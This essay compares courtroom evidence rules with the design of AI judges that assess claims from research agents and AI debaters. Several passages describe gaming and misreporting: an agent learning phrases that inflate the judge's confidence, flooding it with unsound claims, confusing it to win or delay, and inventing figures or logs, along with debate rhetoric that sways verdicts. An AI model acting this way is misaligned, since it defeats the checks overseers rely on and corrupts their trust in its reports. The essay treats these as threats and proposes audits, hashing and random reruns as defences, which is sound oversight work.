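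The models that abstained most were the least accurate. Gemma 3 4B abstained on 6.4% of answers and Qwen3-4B on 4.2%, but Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on hard questions than on easy ones. Philipp and colleagues caution that abstention rates alone do not show whether a grader declines the cases it would get wrong. A grader that never abstains, however, declines none of them. The results are also limited because the study ran the models with little or no reasoning and the physicians often disagreed about which questions were hard.

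Tests of factual knowledge also need to measure accuracy and guessing separately. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports both for its AA-Omniscience test. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is how often it guesses when it cannot answer correctly, instead of admitting that it does not know. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy in November 2026. However, high accuracy does not show what a model does with the questions it cannot answer.

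The hallucination rate differs from selective risk but can strongly affect it. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 60% of the other 40, so it gives 24 wrong answers, and 29% of all its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 5%, so it gives two wrong answers, and about 3% of its answers are wrong. But a low hallucination rate doesn't prove ability, because a model that knows little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

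### When new cases differ from the old ones

Every guarantee here assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both were random draws from the same pool. Some ordinary changes appear harmless. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, and it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later. Fewer than half the pages were the same, but the error rate stayed below the target.

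Nobody in those tests was trying to fool the judge. A research agent optimizing for approval can deliberately change the cases, for example by learning which phrases make the judge confident and adding them to weak claims. The calibration items cannot reveal this because nobody wrote them to target that judge's weaknesses.

An agent can undermine a guarantee without any such skill by submitting more bad claims. Suppose the judge approves 70% of sound claims and 5% of unsound ones. If the calibration set has 300 sound claims and 100 unsound ones, the judge makes 215 approvals, of which five, or 2.3%, are wrong. If claims are easy to file and the judge then receives 1,500 unsound ones alongside the same 300 sound ones, it makes 285 approvals, of which 75, or 26%, are wrong. The judge still tells sound claims from unsound ones as well as before. Its overall error rate might look better, because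 it would also correctly reject many unsound claims, so the laboratory should set a separate target for the error rate among approvals.

The best protection is to keep checking. If engineers rerun a random sample of 59 recent approvals and find no errors, they can again certify an error rate of at most 5% for approvals in that period. At $2,000 each, the reruns cost $118,000, so the laboratory might accept a looser target or a smaller sample. Even a perfect audit covers only past approvals, and an agent can change its tactics the next day.

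### Courts have to decide hard cases

A court usually cannot decline a case just because it is hard. In *Cohens v. Virginia* (1821), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that federal courts have "no more right to decline the exercise of jurisdiction which is given" than to take jurisdiction they lack. Article 4 of the French Civil Code allows a judge to be prosecuted for refusing to rule because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. American federal courts sometimes decline to rule, for instance when a state is already prosecuting someone over the same matter, but these exceptions mainly protect the authority of other courts.

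Courts can decide every case because the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence leaves the judge in doubt. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not. If two equally good thermometers give different readings for the baker's oven and nothing else favours either side, the baker, as plaintiff, loses.

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of proof can decide a close case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, argued that a Maryland school district had offered him an inadequate education plan. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The US Supreme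 Court eventually put the burden back on the side seeking relief, here the parents, but noted that very few cases are so evenly balanced.

A burden of proof is also a cut-off, but for a judge who cannot decline to rule. If a wrong approval does harm *a* and a wrong rejection does harm *b*, approving does no more expected harm than rejecting when (1 − *p*)*a* ≤ *pb*, where *p* is here the probability that the claim is true. This gives *p* ≥ *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two errors are equally harmful, the cut-off is a half, which is roughly the civil standard. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which would put the cut-off for a conviction at ten elevenths, or about 91%.

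### When a default rule is better than abstention

The laboratory could adopt a burden of proof too. A wrong approval costs it $20,000 and a wrong rejection costs $5,000, so the formula gives a cut-off of 80%. The judge would approve claims when it is at least 80% confident in them and reject the rest, without calling an engineer.

Whether the default rule is better than abstaining depends first on what the engineer charges for a rerun. A rerun is most valuable when a claim is exactly 80% likely to be true, because approving and rejecting it both have an expected loss of $4,000. A $2,000 rerun is worth buying for that claim. If a rerun cost more than $4,000, the default rule would be cheaper for every claim, so the judge should never abstain.

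A default rule is also better when somebody has to act before anyone can investigate. If the laboratory must start a training run tonight, a judge that abstains on the new method has in effect chosen the standard one. The laboratory should choose that default deliberately, after comparing how much harm each error would do. It should record the result as "not shown" rather than "refuted", so that nobody later mistakes a lack of evidence for evidence that the method fails. When nobody needs to act, as with a fact-checker's public label, abstention is usually more accurate, because a default verdict would assert something that nobody has established.

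In an AI debate, if a claim fails whenever the judge is unsure, the agent opposing it can win by confusing the judge. An agent that benefits from delay also has a reason to confuse the judge if an unsure judge abstains and the claim goes to a slow human review. Courts sometimes respond to this kind of incentive by shifting the burden of proof to the party with better access to the evidence, which for the new training method is the research agent.

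## Relevance: which evidence and arguments the judge should see

An agent that gains from confusing a judge can supply extra material to do it, such as a log from another experiment, a very long argument, or an alarming but unimportant fact. Courts limit this with relevance rules, which a judge applies to each item of evidence separately.

### Rules 401, 402 and 403

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the outcome. Rule 402 bars irrelevant evidence and admits relevant evidence unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule excludes it. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, delay or needless repetition substantially outweigh its value.

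In a 1977 article, *Modeling Relevance*, the law professor Richard Lempert expressed the test in Rule 401 as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. An item is relevant if its ratio is not 1.

Suppose the laboratory thinks its research agent's new training method has a 40% chance of working, which is odds of 2 to 3. An engineer reruns the experiment once and again sees a gain. If she would see a gain 75% of the time when the method works and 25% of the time when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds become 6 to 3, or a 67% chance. The day she saved the log is irrelevant because she was equally likely to save it on a Tuesday whether or not the method works, which makes the ratio 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1.1 would raise the probability only from 40%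 to 42%, but that is enough to make it relevant under Rule 401.

The bar for relevance is low because a case usually consists of many weak items that are convincing only in combination. A low bar also makes much unwelcome evidence relevant. If the agent's last three methods all failed, this one is probably less likely to work, so a mediator who removes a remark about those failures needs a reason other than irrelevance.

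### How Rule 403 tilts the balance

The usual reason is that the people deciding the case would give the item too much weight. In Lempert's terms, they would assign it too large a likelihood ratio.

Suppose a jury starts at 50%, and an item of evidence with a true likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move it to 60%. The item is so shocking that the jury treats the ratio as 10 and ends at 91%. Admitting the item leaves the jury 31 percentage points too high, while excluding it leaves the jury only 10 points too low. Now suppose the true ratio is 5, so the jury should end at 83%, but it still treats the ratio as 10. Admitting the item leaves the jury 8 points too high, while excluding it leaves the jury 33 points too low. Strong evidence is therefore often worth admitting even if the jury will overrate it. This is one reason Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence only if the danger "substantially"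 outweighs its value.

The danger was great enough in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). After a fight in which someone fired a gun, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. For the firearm charge, they had to prove that he had an earlier conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Old Chief offered to admit this. The prosecutor refused and showed the jury the record of the conviction, which revealed that Old Chief had assaulted and seriously injured a man.

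The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that the trial judge should have excluded the record. It agreed that the record was relevant, but jurors who knew about the earlier assault might convict the defendant of the new one because he seemed like a violent man. His admission would have proved the same point without that risk, and the Court held that a judge should consider such substitutes when assessing an item's value as evidence.

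The majority kept the ruling narrow. A defendant usually cannot force prosecutors to replace their evidence with a bare admission, because jurors expect a full story and may hold gaps against the prosecution. An earlier conviction is different because it is a legal status and not part of the story of the crime. The dissenters would have let the prosecutor choose the proof and relied on a jury instruction to limit the harm.

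Substitution is easy for the operator of an AI judge. Suppose two hours are missing from a training log, and a debater wants to explain the gap with a dramatic account of how the research agent once deleted a colleague's files. If only the gap matters, the operator can instead give the judge one sentence stating which hours are missing.

Rule-makers can also tilt the balance towards exclusion. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has recommended this for cases where a prosecutor wants to use a testifying defendant's earlier convictions to attack his truthfulness. At present, a conviction for a crime that did not involve dishonesty is admissible if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect; under the proposed rule, it would have to do so substantially. The Committee proposed the change after finding that many courts had admitted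 convictions that were inflammatory or similar to the crime charged. An operator could set a similarly strict test for one type of evidence that has misled its AI judge, and leave the ordinary tilt in place for everything else.

### The end of "conditional relevance"

Some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true, which lawyers call conditional relevance. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), prosecutors accused a man of selling videotapes that he knew were stolen. They wanted to show that he had earlier sold suspiciously cheap televisions, which was relevant only if the televisions were stolen too. Under Rule 104(b), the judge can treat such evidence as relevant if a jury could reasonably find that the other fact is true, even if the judge is not convinced that it is.

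*My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) traces conditional relevance in the federal rules to drafting notes from 1972. One example in the notes is a spoken warning, which is evidence of what a person knew only if that person heard it.

In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted unanimously to publish a proposal that would drop the concept of conditional relevance. The committee argued, following a 1992 article by the law professor Ronald Allen, that all relevance depends on some condition, so the separate category only causes confusion. Some courts had applied the lenient test to questions that needed a stricter one, and lawyers had wasted time arguing about conditions that hardly mattered. The rule also left the standard for ordinary relevance unclear. The new version would apply one test to all evidence, whether a jury could reasonably find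 that the item meets Rule 401. The judge could rely on the item itself, other evidence, and common knowledge and experience.

A calculation supports Allen's argument. Suppose a screenshot shows that a rerun produced a gain, but nobody is sure that it comes from a test of the new method. If it does, the gain had an 80% chance of appearing if the method works and 20% if it doesn't. If it comes from some unrelated run, the chance was 50% either way. Let *g* be the probability that the screenshot is from the right run. Then

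LR = (0.8*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*)) / (0.2*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*))

The ratio is 4 when *g* is 1, about 1.9 when *g* is 0.5 and about 1.1 when *g* is 0.1. Doubt about the condition weakens the evidence gradually, and the screenshot becomes irrelevant only when *g* reaches zero. The formula does not separate conditional evidence from other evidence.

The proposal is not yet law. According to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026), the public can comment until 15 February 2027. If the remaining committees, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress does not intervene, the change will take effect on 1 December 2028.

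Berman quotes the proposal's draft note, which makes relevance depend partly on what the jury already knows. In its example, a plaintiff blames an explosion on badly handled nitrogen fertiliser, and a lawyer asks a witness whether the defendant stored any. In a farming area, the judge would probably allow the question at once because jurors are likely to know that the fertiliser is dangerous. In a city, the judge would probably require evidence of the danger first.

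AI judges differ in what they know too. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. One set of 194 requests used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which the models were unlikely to know about. Adding a short note explaining the unfamiliar term raised the models' F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 on average. Similar notes did not consistently help on a second set, in four other languages, probably because most of the models already understood the regional terms. So a note that one AI judge needs may not help the model that replaces it.

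### An admission rule for AI debate

Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate*, built a fact-checking system called PROClaim that has an explicit admission rule. Given a claim about COVID-19, it works as follows:

1. A language model splits the claim into premises that can be checked separately.
2. The system searches a collection of medical abstracts for each premise, then runs one search for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence. Each side sees what the other found.
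3. A model acting as arbiter gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for relevance, *r*, and another for credibility, *c*.
4. The system multiplies the scores. It admits the item if *r* × *c* is above 0.5, marks it as disputed if the product is above 0.1 but no higher than 0.5, and discards the rest.
5. Two models debate the claim using the admitted items. They then swap sides and debate it again.
6. Three other models each give a verdict, and the majority wins.

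On 120 claims, PROClaim was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for a simpler debate between two models. But a single call to GPT-5-mini, given about 19 retrieved passages and no debate, got 85.8%. The single call got only five more claims right than PROClaim, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the comparison gives an operator no reason to pay for PROClaim's courtroom procedure on accuracy, since it used about 211,000 tokens (units of text) per claim. Chowdhury and colleagues defend the extra procedure on other grounds, including that it leaves a record of the arguments and shows when a verdict is unstable.

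They also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the step that searches for new evidence during the debate caused the largest drop in accuracy, 7.5 points. Removing the swap of sides lowered it by 4.2 points, and replacing the three judges with one lowered it by 3.3. The full system's accuracy varied from 79% to 95% over three runs, much more than any of these drops, so even the ranking of the parts is uncertain.

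All of these tests used the admission rule. The simpler debate didn't, but it also lacked the later searches, the swap and the panel. These results therefore don't show whether multiplying relevance by credibility improved the verdicts, made them worse or had no effect.

The admission rule also applied only to the initial evidence. Documents found during the debate had to pass a different test, which rejected near-duplicates of items already in the pool and did not score credibility. In one published example, 21 exhibits passed the admission rule and the final pool held 124 documents. The duplicate test resembles the part of Rule 403 about needless repetition, but it only measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The system could therefore discard a study that independently confirms an earlier one, because the two may be similar in meaning, even though replication is valuable evidence.

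The accuracy figures also depend on a burden of proof. When the panel's verdict was inconclusive, the system recorded the claim as supported, on the theory that a claim stands unless someone refutes it. The 120 claims were all either true or false, so this rule never mislabeled a claim that nobody could settle, as it would in ordinary use.

### Relevance and credibility are not interchangeable

Because the two scores are multiplied, a low score on one can offset a high score on the other. The table applies PROClaim's thresholds to invented scores for four items about the new training method.

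| Item | *r* | *c* | *r* × *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs from the laboratory's own server | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Admitted |
| A rival team's summary of its own rerun | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | Disputed |
| An anonymous message saying that the test images were in the training data | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Discarded |
| A textbook chapter on image classifiers | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Discarded |

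Leaving out the textbook loses nothing. But if the anonymous message is left out, neither the debaters nor the judges will ever learn of it, even though it would decide the case if it were true. A claim's low credibility is a poor reason to hide it, though it should be checked before anyone relies on it. If the message has a 10% chance of being true and a wrong approval wastes $20,000, following it up is worth up to about $2,000, and a program could compare the two sets of images for much less.

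In court, the judge usually decides whether an item is relevant, and the jury decides whether to believe it. If the baker's brother testifies that he saw her oven fail, the manufacturer cannot exclude his testimony by showing that he is biased, but its lawyer can present the bias to the jury. Expert testimony is an exception, because the judge checks its reliability first. An AI debate could follow the same division by screening for relevance with a low threshold, then giving the judge each item that passes, along with its source and the reasons to doubt it.

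That design assumes that the judge can handle doubtful material once it has been warned. If it can't, a stricter filter may be better.

### When extra material does harm

The findings on extra material differ with the kind of material and the task. Alloula and colleagues also shuffled their explanatory notes so that each request came with an unrelated one, and this caused no notable drop in performance. However, the models also seldom changed their judgments when a note or safety policy conflicted with what they had learned in training. Irrelevant notes may therefore have done little harm partly because the models tend to make little use of any material they are given, although explanations of new slang did change their answers.

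Other researchers have found that irrelevant text can clearly reduce accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school maths problems, and the models' accuracy fell sharply. The sentence generally did more damage if it was on the same topic, shared a character's name with the problem or contained a number of plausible size. Those models are now very old, but the pattern is still informative. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Florin Cuconasu and colleagues found that documents on the right topic that did not contain the answer made a question-answering system less accurate, while random documents sometimes made it more accurate.

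Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, distinguish documents that are merely unhelpful from those that mislead. If the question is which building is the tallest in the world, a document that gives only the year the Burj Khalifa was built is unhelpful, while one that names Taipei 101 as the tallest is misleading. In their tests, adding up to three unhelpful documents made little difference. To deal with misleading ones, they trained a small classifier to screen the whole set of documents before a larger model read any of it. This two-stage system was up to 69.4 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary language model.

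That figure overstates the harm from the misleading documents. Won and colleagues defined rejection as the correct response whenever a set contained both good and misleading documents, so a model that disregarded the false document and named the Burj Khalifa would still have been marked wrong. This makes sense if a person will review every rejected set. It would be a disastrous rule for a court, because either side could end any trial by submitting one false exhibit.

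Much of the remaining difference comes from the task. A note about unrelated slang doesn't suggest an answer to whether a request is safe, so a model can ignore it. In question answering, the documents supply the answer, so a false document supplies a false answer. In a maths problem, a model can use an irrelevant number in its calculation. Demir's near misses also fit this pattern, since models often accepted them as the right legal holding.

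For the training method, a log from a speech-recognition project is probably harmless. A log from an earlier version of the same classifier, tested on different images, is much more dangerous, because it looks like the evidence the judge needs even though its true likelihood ratio may be close to 1. A relevance filter that goes by topic would remove the first log and admit the second. The filter therefore has to check the facts that connect an item to the claim, such as the model version, the test set and the date of the run. Rule 104(b) was written for this kind of condition, which suggests that conditional relevance remains useful as a checklist even if the Committee is right to drop it as a legal category.

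### Style that moves verdicts

Material can mislead without containing anything false. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University (2026) tested whether the way an AI debater argues can sway a human judge. They used four detective puzzles with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story.

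The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways. They used its early points as an anchor for what came later, added logical fallacies, replaced plain words with jargon, or made the argument longer. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Including the four unaltered debates, there were 68 dialogues. Each of 369 participants read one and chose a suspect, with a 50-cent bonus for getting it right.

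The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four kinds of rewriting ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, and there was no sign that they differed from one another. The study therefore shows that the four kinds taken together can sway people, but it doesn't show which of them an operator should worry about.

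The estimate may be high for debates in general because the researchers filtered the rewritten dialogues before the study began. Six language models judged each one, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever techniques worked, and it could try far more than four.

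Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The speaking order was fixed within each story, and the true accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where it went first were easier to solve, that could explain some or all of the gap. Otherwise, speaking order may be a bigger problem than style.

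### Removing style without removing substance

A screen modelled on Rule 403 would have to separate how a debater argues from what it argues, and the Brown study shows how hard that is. The researchers lengthened an argument by adding a supporting reason, and created an anchor by changing where information appeared. A participant persuaded by the added reason may have been responding properly to the substance. A screen that cut the argument back to its original length would have to delete that reason.

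Jargon is easier to handle, because a separate model could restate each argument in plain words and the debater could object if the restatement changed the meaning. The effect of order is also manageable, because an operator can show an AI judge the same debate in both orders and see whether the verdict changes. Fallacies are harder to handle than either, since deleting a bad inference may also delete the true fact it started from.

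*Old Chief* suggests replacing an argument where possible instead of striking it. The operator could turn both sides' speeches into lists in the same format, with each claim next to its evidence. This keeps the extra reason and removes most of the rhetoric. The participants' explanations offer some indirect support for this. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But careful readers may notice physical evidence more, so pointing everyone towards it might not help.

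Warnings might also work. The 88 participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. But fewer than a third of participants could identify the altered side, and participants were asked to do so only after giving their verdicts. An AI system that flagged suspicious passages might help the rest, if it did not flag the honest side just as often.

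Liu and colleagues did not test any screen. Testing one with people would be expensive. Judging by the margin of error in their study, an experiment would need about 2,600 participants in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a screen that halved the 8.6-point effect.

### Bentham's case against exclusion

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought courts should exclude almost no evidence. When he published *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* in 1827, English courts refused to hear testimony from the parties to a lawsuit, anyone with a financial interest in the result, and many convicted criminals, on the theory that such people were likely to lie.

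Bentham replied that this is a reason to question a witness closely, not to exclude her. An interested witness often knows more about the facts than anyone else. Even a liar can be useful, because cross-examination may expose the lie and point to the truth. A judge who excludes a witness also has to estimate her credibility before she testifies, when the jury could estimate it afterwards with much more information. Bentham would have excluded only irrelevant evidence and evidence whose value didn't justify the expense, delay or distress it would cause. He thought everything else should go to the people deciding the case, with advice about how to weigh it.

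Bentham largely won the argument about witnesses, and Parliament removed most of these bars from 1843 onwards. His broader position, known as free proof, is closer to French practice, where a criminal court may generally consider any kind of evidence and decides according to its inner conviction. PROClaim's treatment of the anonymous message, by contrast, returns to the rule Bentham attacked, because the system rejects an informant for low credibility before anyone has asked a question.

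The main reply to Bentham is that the people deciding cases make predictable mistakes, and advice does not always correct them. Experiments with mock jurors have repeatedly found that inadmissible evidence affects verdicts even after a judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Similarly, in the Brown study, the altered arguments did better even though an opponent could answer them. When the jury in the earlier example treats a ratio of 1.5 as if it were 10, giving it more evidence makes its verdict worse.

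The law professor Dale Nance defended exclusion on different grounds in *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), arguing that excluding weak evidence gives the parties a reason to produce something better. If the laboratory refuses screenshots, a research agent that has the original logs will submit them. The argument fails for an outsider who has just the screenshot, so the rule should apply only to whoever controls the logs.

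The reply's weak point is its reliance on the person or system that does the excluding. A screening model that shares the judge's weaknesses may admit what misleads the judge and remove what would have helped. Its errors are also hard to catch, like those of O'Keefe's mediator. Bentham's position is therefore the better default for relevance, and only types of evidence shown to mislead the particular judge should be excluded.

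Courts can hardly ever demonstrate this, since they cannot hold the same trial twice. An AI judge can hear the same case with and without an item, without remembering the other hearing. The laboratory could run its judge on the 400 claims that its engineers have settled, once with every item and once with a proposed screen. Suppose the screen corrects 20 verdicts and makes 8 others wrong. If the screen had no real effect on accuracy, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the screen is probably worth keeping. The engineers should then read the 8 cases it made wrong to see what it removed.

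## Reliability: what must be shown before evidence counts

A jury usually can't tell whether a laboratory technique works, so the judge checks expert testimony first and can keep it from the jury even when it is plainly relevant.

### The *Daubert* test

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug the mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none of the studies had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the earlier data. The lower courts rejected this evidence because scientists did not generally accept such methods as proof of what a drug does to people. General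 acceptance had been the test in many courts since 1923.

The Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. A judge must now decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts in dispute. The Court suggested four questions, none of them decisive:

- Can anyone test the theory, and has anyone done so?
- Has the work gone through peer review and publication?
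- What is the technique's error rate?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". When the case went back to the appeals court, the court applied the new test and again excluded the families' experts, partly because none had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

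The error rate is the easiest of the four to establish for an AI system, because its developer can run it on thousands of cases with known answers. Few human experts could state their own error rate.

### How sure the judge must be

Rule 702 now contains a version of the *Daubert* test. Since December 2023, its text has required the party calling an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

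- will help the jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party does not have to show that the expert is right. Two experts who reach opposite conclusions can both pass.

The "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence, was not new. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), an informant arranged to sell cocaine to Angelo Lonardo, who said in a recorded call that he had a friend with questions about it. FBI agents arrested William Bourjaily at the handover with the cocaine and more than $20,000 in his car. Prosecutors could use Lonardo's words against Bourjaily only if the two men were conspirators. The Supreme Court held that the judge had to find that they more likely than not were before admitting the recording.

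But the standard was not in the text of the rules, and many courts left the requirements of Rule 702 for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them. The 2023 amendment was meant to stop that. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed adding the same standard to Rule 104(a), which covers a judge's preliminary decisions about admissibility in general. The standard would apply unless another rule sets a different one.

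Relevance requires much less, because Rule 104(b) asks only for enough evidence that a jury could reasonably find the necessary fact. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an engineer's method of measuring oven temperatures is reliable, but accepts that reasonable people might disagree. The judge must exclude the engineer's opinion, but would let the jury see a temperature reading if the same doubt were about whether it came from the baker's oven.

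This strictness makes sense for evidence that the people deciding the case cannot test themselves, but much less sense for claims that are easy to check, such as the anonymous message about the training data.

### AI output without an expert

An expert who relies on an AI system must satisfy Rule 702, but it is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee's example is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works. The Committee was concerned that the program's faults would be hard to detect and that lawyers cannot cross-examine software.

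According to the law firm Proskauer, the Committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a new Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* quotes the text released that August. It would require "machine-generated evidence" to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same evidence would have to meet them when it came from a witness. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt.

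In May 2026, after two hearings and dozens of comments, the Committee decided not to advance the rule. It told its parent committee, which met in June, that it would study the subject further, and it attached a redraft. The redraft keeps the four requirements but makes three changes:

- It covers artificial intelligence instead of everything a machine generates.
- The party offering the output must ordinarily call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", the judge may rely on other proof.
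- That party must give the other side reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond.

The exception answers commenters who thought unbiased validation tests might show that a system is reliable even if no expert explains it. For an AI adjudicator, the order should probably be reversed, with validation as the normal proof of reliability and expert explanation as the supplement. Even a large model's developers can't fully explain how it reached a particular conclusion, but they can measure how often it is wrong. But a validation test has to resemble the case at hand, and it may take an expert to tell whether it does.

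### The dispute over Rule 707

According to the trade site Lexvisio (2026), the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. That argument is not very convincing, because Rule 702 applies to witnesses and not to printouts.

A more troubling objection was that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the rule's goals but predicted that its text would encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that a rule for AI output offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to leave the expert out. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is strong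 if judges are already admitting such evidence without scrutiny. The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert also removes much of the temptation to omit one.

Supporters compared AI output to expert opinion. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because it thought the two often serve the same purpose and should meet the same standard. Commenters disagreed about whether parties were offering AI output without experts yet. Some wanted to wait and see how AI develops, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought it was already happening, especially in criminal cases.

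Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different way to close the gap, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would be hearsay, which courts generally exclude unless an exception applies. The Committee had doubted that hearsay law fits AI, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement. But an engineer in a laboratory can put the same question to an AI system a hundred times with one detail changed, which no lawyer can do with a human witness.

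The Committee returned to the subject in Boston on 15 October 2026, but it is unclear whether it decided anything about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their project on AI rules, and cites the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for any version of the rule more than three years after May 2026.

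### Proving where a file came from

A reliable method is no use if someone invented the data. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the panel on deepfakes that opened the Boston meeting. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the Committee that she does not expect science ever to provide a way to detect AI images. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic material.

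At present a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is genuine, which a witness who recognises it can usually provide. A working draft of Rule 901(c) would add a stricter procedure for suspected AI fabrications. The challenger would first have to produce evidence of fabrication, not just allege it. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. A draft note says a witness's word will not ordinarily meet that standard, because a good fake can fool someone who was there.

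The Committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed eight facts that could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight can be seen or heard in the evidence itself. The rest concern its history, so the list favours whoever keeps the records.

Fabrication does not yet seem common in federal courts. In a January 2026 survey, 15 of 931 judges had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, but the survey could not include fakes that nobody questioned. One response described a Texas case in which fabricated material from an informant led to an indictment before prosecutors dropped the case, though nobody has established that AI produced the material.

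The draft saves effort in ordinary cases by requiring strong proof only after a challenge, but this depends on an opponent with a reason to look for flaws. When a single AI judge reads one agent's report, there is no such opponent, so the operator must run the checks on every submission or on a random sample.

### Checks an operator can run

The laboratory can record provenance more easily than a court can, because it owns the computers. When a training run ends, the laboratory's server can save the logs, the code version, the date and a hash of each log. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. If the research agent later submits a log with a different hash, the judge should not rely on it. A matching hash is evidence that the log is unchanged since the server recorded it, but not that the run was conducted honestly.

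Checking a result from code requires rerunning the code, though not always in full. Retraining both models costs the laboratory $2,000. Rescoring the saved models on the test images might cost a few dollars and would show if the 74% figure had been invented. Rescoring can't replace retraining, though, because it would not reveal that a model had trained on the test images.

An operator can also check a sample of the results. Suppose a report contains 20 figures, of which four are false. Rerunning five at random will catch at least one false figure with probability

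1 − C(16, 5)/C(20, 5) = 1 − 4,368/15,504 ≈ 72%.

The operator has to choose the five after the agent submits its report. Otherwise the agent could make sure that those five are correct.

Training the same model twice rarely gives exactly the same accuracy, so the laboratory needs to decide beforehand how large a difference matters. If repeated runs of unchanged code have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A rerun that scores 73.4% is then consistent with the reported 74%, while one that scores 71% needs an explanation.

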